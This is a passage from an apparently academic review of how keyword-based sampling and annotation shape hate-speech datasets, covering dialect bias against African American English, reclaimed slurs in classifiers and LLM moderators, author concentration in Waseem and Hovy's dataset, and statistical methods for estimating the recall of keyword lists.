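Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tested whether this matters for classifiers. They trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, on each of five datasets: Waseem and Hovy's, a second one by Waseem that feminist and anti-racism activists labelled, Davidson's from 2017, Golbeck's and Founta's. All five classifiers used words and phrases of up to three words. They then drew 1,000 tweets at random from each of the two groups, counted how many each classifier assigned to each label, and repeated this 1,000 times.

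In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers gave black-aligned tweets a negative label significantly more often. The two exceptions were for the racism label, which the two classifiers trained on Waseem's data rarely assigned. Most of the racist examples in those datasets are anti-Muslim.

The researchers then repeated the test using only tweets that contained "n\*gga", and again using only tweets that contained "b\*tch". This removes the effect of one group using the word more often. The last three columns of the table show how many times as often black-aligned tweets received the label, so a value of 1 means no disparity.

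| Dataset and label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, with "n\*gga" | Ratio, with "b\*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson 2017, hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson 2017, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
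| Founta, hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Most of the gaps shrink, which suggests that much of the original disparity came from how often people use these words. The 2017 dataset had the largest gaps in the first test, and they nearly disappear. Founta's hate label is the main exception. Among tweets with "b\*tch", that classifier labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned tweets hateful. The researchers expect that some of the remaining disparity comes from other listed words, and some from innocuous features of the dialect that tend to occur in tweets with negative labels.

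The error rate can also be high even when the ratio is near 1. The classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled as hateful 58% of black-aligned tweets containing "n\*gga" and 65% of white-aligned ones. The higher rate for white-aligned tweets would be expected if outsiders use the word with more hostility, but 58% is very high for a word that African Americans typically use innocuously.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody had labelled the 15.6 million tweets for abuse, so part of the disparity could reflect real differences in what people wrote. They expected any real difference in racist language to run the other way, since white people often direct it at African Americans, and they had no reason to expect a difference in sexism in either direction.

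### What changes when annotators know the dialect

Sap and colleagues started from the labels. They estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English and compared this with the annotators' decisions. The correlation was 0.42 with the offensive label in Davidson's dataset and 0.35 with the abusive label in Founta's. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one.)

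They also checked whether any single word was responsible for the correlations by taking one word at a time, removing all tweets that contained it, and recalculating. Almost all the correlations held, except for Founta's hateful label, where removing tweets with "n\*gga" or its plural reduced the correlation from 0.14 to 0.05.

Classifiers trained on these labels repeated the pattern on new tweets. The team also ran them on tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, to avoid relying only on estimated dialect. The classifier trained on Davidson's data labeled tweets by African American participants offensive at 1.5 times the rate for tweets by white participants.

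The team ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group of workers saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect, and a third also saw the author's probable race. Each tweet received five judgements in each condition. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

| What workers saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
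|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced how offensive workers thought a tweet could be to someone, but only information about race significantly changed how offensive they found it themselves.

Besides naming a dialect, the instructions told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave "n\*gga" as an example. Some workers may have just followed the hint. About three quarters of the workers were white, and people who don't want to seem prejudiced may answer more cautiously once someone mentions race. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that such information can reinforce annotators' biases instead of suppressing them.

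### Separating selection from labelling

A made-up example helps separate the effect of the list from that of the annotators. Two groups post 10,000 tweets each, and the list contains a swear word and "bird". Group A uses the swear word in 200 tweets and group B uses it in 50, while both groups use "bird" in 50 tweets each. In each group, 20 of the tweets with the swear word are abusive, and all the other matches are harmless.

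| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets matched | 250 | 100 |
| Labelled abusive if annotators go by the swear word | 200 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| Labelled abusive if annotators go by the meaning | 20 (8%) | 20 (20%) |
| Abusive share of all 10,000 tweets | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Annotators who judge tweets by the word alone treat both groups alike but still produce a dataset in which group A looks much more abusive. A classifier trained on it could learn to treat group A's dialect as a sign of abuse. Annotators who judge by meaning label every tweet correctly, but group B then looks more abusive, although the groups are equally abusive overall. Selection distorts the comparison in both cases, and the labelling determines which group looks worse. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) likewise warns that models may learn a spurious link between African American English and abuse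 even from perfect labels.

The disparities that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber measured can't be divided between selection and labelling, because their classifiers were trained on finished datasets that reflected both. Comparing tweets that contain the same keyword shows how much word frequency contributes, but it doesn't correct the labels. Founta's dataset began with a random sample and still produced large gaps, but it is only a partial check because Founta's team added tweets with Hatebase terms and the annotators relied heavily on keywords.

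The correlations that Sap and colleagues report also mix the effects of selection and labelling. Their experiment isolates labelling, because the tweets stayed the same and only the information given to annotators changed. Changing the task description lowered the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English by 9 to 12 percentage points, but the published shares cover only those tweets, so they don't show how much of the gap between dialects would close. To isolate selection, researchers would have to give the same annotators a keyword sample and a random sample of the same people's tweets, which neither team did.

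### When harmless matches help

Harmless matches can be useful if their labels are right, because a classifier can learn from them that a slur isn't always abuse. Yin and Zubiaga trained the language model BERT separately on Davidson's, Founta's and AbuseEval's data and tested each version on tweets from its own dataset. The version trained on Davidson's data was much less likely than the other two to flag harmless tweets that contained a keyword. It recognised harmless tweets about equally well whether or not they contained a keyword.

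Davidson's dataset has about 161 harmless matches per 1,000 tweets, compared with 55 in Founta's and 41 in AbuseEval. Keyword sampling is therefore an efficient way to collect harmless examples, which is a reason to keep some ambiguous words in a list. The examples have to cover the right uses, though, because a classifier learns very little about reclaimed slurs from tweets about birds. And if annotators label friendly uses of the n-word offensive, the classifier learns to do the same.

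Sabadin and colleagues report that four models tested by HateCheck's creators in 2021 handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs right. They suggest that this is because the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but little harmless use of slurs, though they didn't examine the data to confirm it.

Correct labels may be hard to obtain even from the people a slur targets. Chance and colleagues recruited Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators through professional networks in AI and asked each to judge posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. Agreement on whether the use was derogatory, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.19 for the n-word, 0.27 for "f\*g" and its variants, and 0.33 for "b\*tch". Agreement on whether the slur was reclaimed was no higher than 0.21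 in any group. The annotators saw only the text of each post, without the poster's profile or the surrounding conversation. A dataset can preserve this disagreement by keeping every annotator's answer instead of only the majority label.

### Reclaimed slurs in newer models

Platforms are now replacing Perspective with large language models. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight such systems on the 300 posts from the earlier study. Their agreement with the annotators' majority vote, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance), ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, where only one system did better than chance, at 0.04. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some systems and made others worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, but its scores also fell for derogatory posts, so it would miss more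 real attacks.

These results are weaker evidence against the systems than they seem. Annotators barely agreed with one another about the n-word, and no system can agree closely with a majority vote that might change with a few different annotators. The systems, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old by 2026 standards.

Newer systems still flag harmless text. Sabadin and colleagues used HateCheck to test a small version of Qwen3Guard, a 2025 safety model. It flagged 52% of harmless reclaimed slurs and about 65% of counter-speech. Across all the harmless English test cases, the small version flagged 41% and a larger version flagged 26%. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds such systems. Qwen3Guard's makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

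Information about the speaker seems to help some models judge posts. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* tested GPT-4o on simulated posts that showed who the author was. The model's decisions matched people's judgements, particularly on the norms for reclaimed slurs. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* extends the comparison to more models and 1,854 people. The larger models came close to human judgement, but demographic biases were still pervasive.

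In other models, the same information makes the bias worse. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, found that four open models were far more likely to call a remark very offensive when the text attributed it to a Black person. Such information had made Sap's human annotators less likely to call a remark offensive.

Real posts often don't reveal the author's identity, so a system has to infer it. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) trained a model to estimate from a tweet and the user's profile whether the writer belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, then used the estimate to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. This approach did about as well as a standard model without the estimate.

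## How the choice of words shapes the dataset

A keyword list determines what kind of abuse annotators see. A slur list contains slurs and swear words, and retrieves abuse that uses them. A topic-word list contains terms that aren't abusive, such as "immigrant", and retrieves posts about subjects that attract abuse, whether or not the posts contain swearing. A third method, boosted random sampling, starts with random posts and adds some that are likely to be abusive. These methods produce datasets that differ in how much of the abuse is explicit, what it is about and who wrote it.

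### Abuse with no listed word

Yin and Zubiaga searched three datasets for 1,830 slurs and swear words taken from Hatebase and No Swearing. The table shows how many abusive and offensive posts contained none of them.

| Dataset | How researchers chose posts | Abusive posts | With no listed word | Share | Offensive posts with no listed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Slur list | 1,430 | 22 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
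| Founta | Boosted random sampling | 4,965 | 2,292 | 46.2% | 12.5% |
| AbuseEval | Mostly topic words and everyday phrases | 2,927 | 2,163 | 73.9% | 58.7% |

"Abusive" means hateful in the first two datasets. In AbuseEval it covers any intentional abuse, including attacks on individuals that are unrelated to their identity.

The 1.5% for Davidson's dataset is close to circular, because Davidson's team kept only tweets that contained a Hatebase term, and Yin and Zubiaga then looked for Hatebase terms. The 22 exceptions are probably there because the two teams used different copies of the list or matched words differently. The figure is therefore not evidence of how common implicit hate is on Twitter, but it does mean that the dataset has only 22 examples for someone who wants to study hateful tweets without slurs.

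In all three datasets, offensive posts are more likely than abusive ones to contain a listed word, so searching for those words favours posts that are merely offensive. Of the posts with either label, 7% are abusive in Davidson's dataset, 15% in Founta's and 63% in AbuseEval. Yin and Zubiaga attribute these differences to the search, but some of the variation must come from the labels, because AbuseEval's annotators could call a personal attack abusive when the other two teams' annotators would have had to call it offensive.

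### How often keywords occur and how closely they track the labels

Yin and Zubiaga call a dataset keyword-intensive if a large share of its posts contain a listed word, and keyword-dependent if the presence of a listed word correlates strongly with the label. A dataset can be one without the other. If every post contained a slur, for example, the dataset would be as keyword-intensive as possible, but the presence of a slur couldn't separate hateful posts from harmless ones. How posts are chosen largely determines how keyword-intensive a dataset is, while the annotators have more influence on how keyword-dependent it is.

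Yin and Zubiaga used the chi-squared test to measure how keyword-dependent each dataset is, but the test's statistic grows with the size of the dataset. Dividing it by the number of posts removes that effect and does not change how the datasets rank. Founta's dataset is the most keyword-dependent and Davidson's is the least.

| Dataset | Posts with a listed word | Abusive or offensive, among posts with one | Abusive or offensive, among posts without | Chi-squared per post |
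|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 99.1% | 83.7% | 22.3% | 0.02 |
| AbuseEval | 14.6% | 71.6% | 26.3% | 0.13 |
| Founta | 31.9% | 82.7% | 8.4% | 0.57 |

Chi-squared has another weakness: it stays low when nearly all posts contain a listed word, as in Davidson's dataset, however the annotators treat the words. Comparing the two middle columns avoids this problem. Posts with a listed word were 9.9 times as likely as other posts to get a negative label in Founta's dataset, 3.8 times in Davidson's and 2.7 times in AbuseEval. Founta's dataset is clearly the most keyword-dependent on both measures. The least dependent is Davidson's by chi-squared but AbuseEval by this comparison, although the figure for Davidson's is based on only 220 tweets without a listed word.

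In Davidson's dataset, 5.7% of tweets with a listed word are labelled hateful, compared with 10% of those without one. The second figure is only 22 of 220 tweets, so the difference may mean little. Still, the figures show that once tweets have been collected by searching for slurs, the presence of a slur is no longer a useful sign of hate.

How strongly a slur indicates hate depends on its type. In Davidson's dataset, slurs about sexual orientation are fairly common in hateful tweets and very rare in the rest, whereas slurs about nationality and class are most common in tweets that annotators labelled neither hateful nor offensive. Ethnic slurs are also common in those tweets, but in Founta's dataset they are about five times as likely to appear in hateful tweets as in other tweets.

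### More implicit abuse in topic-word datasets

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) compared six datasets by the share of abusive posts that contain at least one word from the Lexicon of Abusive Words. They merged labels such as racist, sexist and offensive into a single abusive label.

| Dataset | Source | Method | Abusive posts | Explicit share of abuse |
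|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | Boosted random | 9.6% | 76.9% |
| Founta | Twitter | Boosted random | 14.1% | 75.9% |
| Razavi | Various | Boosted random | 31.9% | 64.7% |
| Warner | Various | Chosen subjects | 14.3% | 51.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | Chosen subjects | 35.3% | 44.4% |
| Kumar | Facebook | Chosen subjects | 58.1% | 32.7% |

For the first three datasets, researchers drew a random sample and then raised its share of abuse. The Kaggle team, for example, added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. For the other three, researchers chose the subjects in advance. Waseem and Hovy used search terms, and Kumar's team picked Facebook pages on topics that tend to attract abuse.

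None of the six datasets was collected with a slur list like Davidson's. Yin and Zubiaga found that 98.5% of the hateful tweets in Davidson's dataset contain a listed word. The abuse in a dataset is thus almost entirely explicit when it is collected with a slur list, about two thirds to three quarters explicit with boosted random sampling, and between a third and a half explicit when collected by subject. Yin and Zubiaga's figure for Founta's hateful tweets is 54%, lower than the 76% in the table, because it leaves out tweets that are only offensive. Including those raises their figure to 82%.

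When a dataset is collected by searching for slurs and swear words, most of its abusive examples contain profanity. Searching for topic words finds more abuse without profanity, but all of it concerns the listed topics, and a few people who post about them constantly can supply most of it.

### How boosting adds explicit abuse

Wiegand and colleagues leave open why boosted random samples contain so much explicit abuse. It may be the most common kind on social media, or annotators may notice it more easily. In Founta's dataset, the boosting itself is a third explanation.

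Founta and colleagues collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public 1% stream between 30 March and 9 April 2017. After removing spam, plain retweets and tweets in other languages, they drew 70,000 at random. They then added 10,000 tweets that had a strongly negative automatic sentiment score (below −0.7) and contained at least one word from Hatebase or No Swearing, a dictionary of offensive words. Because of this selection, any abuse in the boosted part is explicit.

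The boosted part is only an eighth of the dataset, but it seems to contain most of the abuse. About 18.5% of all judgements were abusive or hateful, which corresponds to roughly 14,800 of the 80,000 tweets. Founta and colleagues give a figure of about 4% for the random sample. This can't be a share of the random tweets alone, because 4% of 70,000 is 2,800, and even if all 10,000 boosted tweets were abusive, the total would be only 12,800. The 4% comes from a comparison of 10,000 random tweets with 10,000 boosted ones and is probably a share of all 20,000, in which case about 8% of random tweets were abusive or hateful. The random part would then contain about 5,600 abusive or hateful tweets and the boosted part about 9,200, or just over 60% of the total. The estimate is rough because it treats shares of judgements as shares of tweets. Although Wiegand and colleagues describe this dataset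 as almost a random sample, a keyword list probably brought in most of its abuse.

### Profanity in hateful posts

In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) compare datasets, including a true random sample, by counting how many hateful posts in each contain a swear word. They leave out ambiguous words such as "bloody".

| Dataset | How researchers chose posts | Hateful posts with a swear word |
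|---|---|---|
| Founta | Boosted random sampling | 73.9% |
| Davidson | Slur list | 69.8% |
| Gab Hate Corpus | Random sample | 28.2% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Mostly topic words | 17.6% |
| Stormfront | Posts from one white-nationalist forum | 7.8% |
| Latent Hatred | Hate groups' accounts, listed words removed | 3.2% |

The Gab Hate Corpus consists of 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, sampled at random rather than by keyword. Of these posts, 9.1% are hateful, and just over a quarter of the hateful ones contain a swear word. This suggests that the 70% in Davidson's dataset has more to do with the keyword list than with how people usually express hate, although the true share on Twitter could be higher than on Gab because Gab users may swear less. Users of Stormfront, a forum devoted to hatred of other groups, hardly swore at all.

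ElSherief's own 3.2% is low by design. The team took tweets from the three most-followed hate group accounts for each of eight ideologies. They kept tweets containing nouns, adjectives or hashtags typical of the ideology, then removed any with a word from Hatebase or No Swearing. Annotators still labelled 933 of the remaining tweets explicit hate and 4,909 implicit. People evidently regard some hate as explicit even without a listed word, as with the Nigerian tweet about northern people.

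These percentages are comparable only within one study. ElSherief and colleagues found a swear word in 74% of Founta's hateful tweets, but Yin and Zubiaga, whose list also covers slurs, found a match in only 54%. The teams used different lists and releases of the dataset, which may explain the gap. Both studies found that searching for slurs produces a dataset full of profanity. ElSherief and Wiegand both place Waseem and Hovy's dataset far below Founta's.

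### The search terms behind Waseem and Hovy's dataset

Waseem and Hovy (2016) is the best-documented example of how topic words shape a dataset. The paper, *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, lists all 17 search terms, which fall roughly into five groups.

| Kind of term | Terms |
|---|---|
| Slurs and insults | The n-word, "feminazi", "sjw" (social justice warrior) |
| Arguments about gender | "WomenAgainstFeminism", "notallmen", "blameonenotall", "gamergate" |
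| Religion, ethnicity and migration | "islam terrorism", "arab terror", "asian drive", "immigrant", "jsil" |
| Complaints that others claim to be victims | "victimcard", "victim card", "racecard", "race card" |
| Television | "MKR" |

"MKR" stands for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest whose viewers often posted sexist remarks about the female contestants. Waseem and Hovy collected 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled 16,914 of them.

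The search terms clearly affected which words are common under each label. The most frequent words in the racist tweets are "islam", "muslims" and "muslim", with "mohammed" and "prophet" a little further down. In the sexist tweets, "#mkr" comes third and "kat", the name of a contestant, comes fifth. Waseem and Hovy themselves called this a sampling effect.

Later descriptions overstate the role of the cooking show. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most of the sexist tweets relate to it. Filip Klubička and Raquel Fernández had already found, in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, that about 13.6% of them contain its hashtag or account name. Other tweets may discuss the show without naming it, but well over a thousand would have to do so to make a majority.

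### Football without a football search term

Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in two Twitter datasets by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word occurs in abusive posts than chance would predict:

PMI = log (share of posts with the word that are abusive ÷ share of all posts that are abusive)

In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, 35.3% of the posts are abusive. A word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with abuse is the logarithm of a ratio: the share of posts containing the word that are abusive, divided by the share of all posts that are abusive. A word that occurs only in abusive posts has the highest possible ratio, 1 ÷ 0.353, or about 2.8. A word with no connection to abuse has a ratio of 1 and a PMI of zero.

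In Founta's dataset, the ten words ranked highest by PMI with abusive posts are all swear words, slurs or insults. In Waseem and Hovy's, they are "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". PMI can exaggerate the importance of rare words, because a word that occurs only once, in an abusive post, gets the top score. But Wiegand and colleagues report that the sports words are also very frequent. Many of the tweets argue that women shouldn't commentate on football.

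A dataset of sexism can reasonably include such tweets, but this one contains almost no ordinary tweets about football, so the word itself looks like a sign of abuse. A classifier trained on the dataset flagged 70% of new tweets that mentioned football or sport.

Search terms can become associated with abusive or harmless posts in the same way. "WomenAgainstFeminism" occurs more often in abusive tweets and "gamergate" more often in harmless ones, although neither word is abusive. Warner and Hirschberg's dataset has the same problem with "CBS" and "Hollywood", which appear in posts claiming that Jews control the media. Nearly 80% of its 256 mentions of "Jew" are also in abusive posts. In Kumar's dataset, ordinary Arabic names such as Nahid are strongly associated with abuse.

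None of Waseem and Hovy's 17 search terms relates to sport, so the football tweets must have come in some other way. They most likely came from the small number of prolific users Waseem and Hovy had also picked out during their first searches.

### Three accounts and most of the hate

Several teams have since downloaded the dataset and counted who wrote the hateful tweets, and their published figures look contradictory. According to figures Vidgen and Derczynski cite, two people wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one wrote 99% of the racist tweets. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) attributes 65% of all the hate speech to two users, a figure from Arango, Pérez and Poblete's *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019). *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) gives only the number of authors.

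| Count | Racist tweets | Authors | Share by top author | Sexist tweets | Authors | Share by top author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 1,972 | 9 | – | 3,383 | 613 | – |
| Klubička and Fernández | 1,942 | 5 | 99% | 3,126 | 523 | 42% |
| *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* | 1,939 | 5 | – | 3,148 | 527 | – |
| Arango and colleagues | – | 8 | 96% | – | 491 | 44% |

The figures differ mostly because they cover different accounts. Klubička and Fernández found that one account posted 1,927 of the racist tweets and two others posted 1,320 and 964 of the sexist ones. The "70%" figure refers to the two sexist accounts, which posted 73% of the sexist tweets. The 65% figure covers the racist account and the larger sexist one, which together posted 64% of the hateful tweets by Klubička and Fernández's counts. All three accounts together posted 83% of the hateful tweets.

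Some of the published counts still disagree. Arango and colleagues found eight people who had sent racist tweets in late 2018, while Klubička and Fernández had found five in May 2017. Deleted tweets and lost accounts can't explain the increase, because they make later downloads smaller. Arango and colleagues also give the top sexist author's share as both 40% and 44%. Waseem and Hovy report 614 senders of harmless tweets, while Klubička and Fernández count 1,334 people who sent only harmless tweets. These differences don't change the result much. Without the three accounts, about 857 hateful tweets remain, only 15 of them racist, in a dataset of some 16,000. Two racist tweets picked at random in the full dataset have a 98% chance of coming from the same account.

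The labelling rules made this worse. One of Waseem and Hovy's criteria counts an ambiguous tweet on a relevant topic as offensive if its author has an offensive screen name. The account behind nearly all the racist tweets was called "Vile Islam", so the name may have decided the label for some of its tweets.

The two accounts that supplied the most "sexist" tweets were called "Yes You're Sexist" and "Male Tears #4648", which suggests that their owners collected other people's sexist remarks to mock them. The frequent words "not", "sexist" and "#notsexist" would fit an account that looked for people who deny being sexist and then say something sexist. Klubička and Fernández found the retweet marker "RT" in about 30% of the dataset's hateful tweets, and noted that the annotators had labelled quotations as hateful even when the person quoting was objecting. If the two accounts mostly repeated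 what others had written, the sexist tweets are more varied in style than the author counts imply. It would also mean that the dataset's largest sources of "sexist" tweets were opponents of sexism, and that the football tweets reflect what those people chose to mock.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to topic words, because Waseem and Hovy chose some of the users as well as the words. As a simple remedy, Arango and colleagues limited each user to 250 tweets per label. This cut the hateful tweets in their copy from 4,839 to 1,490 and the harmless ones from 10,110 to 4,086, so a few users dominate both parts of the dataset.

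For most datasets, only the original team can count authors this way, because the published files contain only text and labels. When Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of a 2019 hate speech competition which tweets shared an author, the organisers declined to say, citing European privacy law and arguing that detection should be about language, not users. The privacy concern is reasonable, but the organisers could have published the number of tweets per anonymous author without identifying anyone.

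Vidgen and Derczynski warn of a similar risk in posts collected over a short period, which may all concern one event. They also note that researchers have sampled far-right communities more than far-left ones, so classifiers may learn a right-wing style of writing along with the hate.

### Both methods on the same text

Wiegand's six datasets differ in both source site and sampling method, so either could explain the differences in explicit abuse. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the two by sampling the same text in two ways. They used two collections of already labeled comments, with 312,737 from Wikipedia's discussion pages and about 1.8 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. They drew samples of 20,000 from each collection, either at random or from comments containing topic words such as "immigration",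 "muslim" and "feminism". For Civil Comments, they also tried the single word "Trump".

Three native speakers checked the 551 abusive words in the basic version of Wiegand's lexicon so that it could be used to identify explicit abuse. They kept only 151, rejecting words such as "aloof" and "gossip". The table uses this shorter list.

| Sample | Abusive comments | Explicit share of abuse | Harmless comments with a listed word |
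|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random | 9.5% | 64.0% | 14.8% |
| Wikipedia, topic words | 6.2% | 65.2% | 25.3% |
| Civil Comments, random | 8.1% | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| Civil Comments, topic words | 9.3% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| Civil Comments, "Trump" | 13.6% | 39.4% | 19.9% |

On Wikipedia, the sampling method made almost no difference to the share of abuse that was explicit. On Civil Comments, topic words raised that share, the opposite of Wiegand's pattern. The gap between the two sites, about 32 percentage points in the random samples, is much larger than the effect of the sampling method on either site. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method, and they found the same when they compared classifiers. Topic words also didn't reliably find more abuse than random sampling, and on Wikipedia they found less.

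Comment length may be one reason for the higher explicit share. Harmless comments in the topic samples also contain more listed words, possibly because longer comments are more likely to include both a topic word and a swear word.

The choice of lexicon matters at least as much as the site. In the random Wikipedia sample, the explicit share of abuse is 64% with the hand-checked list, 80% with the basic version of Wiegand's lexicon and 91% with the extended one. But the extended lexicon also matches 77% of the harmless comments, so it contains many ordinary words. Wiegand and colleagues used this version, according to Razo and Kübler, and call their explicit shares lower bounds because the lexicon must miss some abusive words. The ordinary words in it could just as easily make those shares too high. Wiegand and colleagues did read a sample of posts and were fairly confident that the order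 of the six datasets would hold.

Razo and Kübler's experiment doesn't fully reproduce what Waseem and Hovy did. The Wikipedia collection already included extra comments from blocked users, and Razo and Kübler used broad topic words, without hashtags from a single argument or hand-picked authors. A narrower list on a site with a few very active users could still produce the distortions in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Razo and Kübler also didn't test a slur list, but no test is needed to know that such a list returns only posts that contain its words.

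## How much abuse a keyword list misses

To measure a list's recall, researchers have to label both the posts it matched and posts it did not. Those who have done so estimate that lists miss from about a tenth to more than nine tenths of hateful posts. Much of this variation comes from which words were on the list and how the researchers chose the unmatched posts.

### What the matches can't reveal

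Suppose a platform has a million posts and a keyword list matches 6,000 of them. A research team draws 1,500 of the matches at random, and annotators find that 500 are hateful. Each matched post had a 0.25 probability (1,500 ÷ 6,000) of entering the sample, which is called its inclusion probability. To estimate totals, the team divides one by this probability and so counts each labelled post as four. The list therefore matched about 2,000 hateful posts.

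The same kind of weighting corrected the capped sample of slurs, where one post with the most common word represented 242 posts. Each post's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, so the method works for any post that had some chance, however small. The 994,000 unmatched posts had none, so no labelled post represents them and reweighting can't recover them. The four platforms in the table would all give the team the same 1,500 labels.

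| Hateful posts among the unmatched | Hateful posts in total | Prevalence | Recall of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 100% |
| 900 | 2,900 | 0.29% | 69% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 20% |
| 30,000 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 6% |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no statistical method can give a useful upper limit on the number of missed posts when only the matches are labelled. Suppose a formula calculates such a limit from those labels and the text of every other post, and the limit has to be right 95% of the time, whatever the truth is. A second platform could have the same posts and the same labels on the matches, but with all 994,000 unmatched posts hateful. The formula would return the same limit for both platforms because it receives identical information. To be right about the second platform,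 that limit has to be 994,000 at least 95% of the time, which is just the number of unmatched posts and so gives the team no new information.

A team could estimate the list's recall by borrowing a prevalence figure from a random sample that someone else has labelled. The average of 0.29% from the eight-language Twitter study gives a recall of 69%, but that study's French figure of 0.60% gives 33%. Its Portuguese figure of 0.11% implies 1,100 hateful posts in total, fewer than the list has already found. A borrowed figure is reliable only to the extent that the two datasets have similar platforms, periods and definitions of hate.

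### Adding a sample of unmatched posts

The remedy is to label some of the posts that the list did not match. Suppose the team draws 10,000 of the 994,000 at random and finds nine hateful ones. Each of these posts had an inclusion probability of about 1%, so each stands for 99.4 posts, and the list missed roughly 895 hateful posts. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which deals with searches for documents in general, estimates recall from two random samples in this way:

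recall = (N₁ × p₁) ÷ (N₁ × p₁ + N₀ × p₀)

N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of matched and unmatched posts, and p₁ and p₀ are the hateful shares in the two samples. Here that gives 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 895), or 69%.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on nine posts. A 95% confidence interval for the number of missed posts runs from about 410 to 1,700, so recall could be anywhere from 54% to 83%, even if the figure of 2,000 is exact. A team that read only 1,000 unmatched posts would have a 40% chance of finding no hateful ones, in which case it would estimate the list's recall at 100%.

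A sample with no hateful posts is still informative if the team reports an upper limit instead of a single estimate. If the team reads *n* unmatched posts and finds none hateful, the 95% upper limit on the hateful share of unmatched posts is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Unmatched posts read, none hateful | Hateful posts missed, at most | Recall, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14,800 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 2,970 | 40% |
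| 10,000 | 298 | 87% |
| 30,000 | 99 | 95% |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no method can do much better. To rule out *m* missed posts among N₀ unmatched ones, a team has to read on the order of N₀ ÷ *m* unmatched posts. Labelling every match doesn't reduce that number, and neither does using earlier labels to choose the next post. At 100 posts an hour and three annotators per post, labelling 10,000 unmatched posts takes 300 annotator-hours, compared with 45 for the 1,500 matches.

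The team also has to finalize the list before reading the unmatched sample. If it adds words from the nine missed posts and checks the longer list against the same sample, the list will appear to miss nothing, so testing the longer list requires a fresh sample. The calculation also assumes that the labels are correct, which is optimistic for hate speech. If annotators mislabel one in 2,000 harmless posts as hateful, the 10,000 unmatched posts will yield about five false cases in addition to the nine real ones, and the estimated recall will fall from 69% to 59%.

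When the target is common, a small sample of comments that match no keyword is enough to estimate what a list misses. Koch and colleagues labelled 200 such comments per country for their dataset of comments about gender. Of the dataset's 9,600 comments, 4,443 were about gender. About 2,970 of these were keyword matches and 1,337 were from the random sample, which leaves around 136 of the 600 comments without a keyword, or 23% (19% to 26% allowing for rounding in the published figures). Among random comments the share was 30%, so comments that the 1,530-entry list doesn't match are nearly as likely to be about gender as comments chosen at random. If the list matched a fifth of all comments, it would miss about 61% of those about gender.

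The same 200 posts would be of little use for hate speech, because at the Nigerian rate of 0.16% they would contain only 0.3 hateful posts on average.

### What low recall does to a finding

Researchers can fix low precision by discarding the harmless matches, but they can't analyse posts they never collected. For this reason, Wankmüller (2022), in *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems*, considers recall slightly more important than precision when choosing texts for a study. Her example is a study of attitudes to Joe Biden that collects comments containing "Biden". It misses people who call him only "Sleepy Joe", whose attitudes are probably different.

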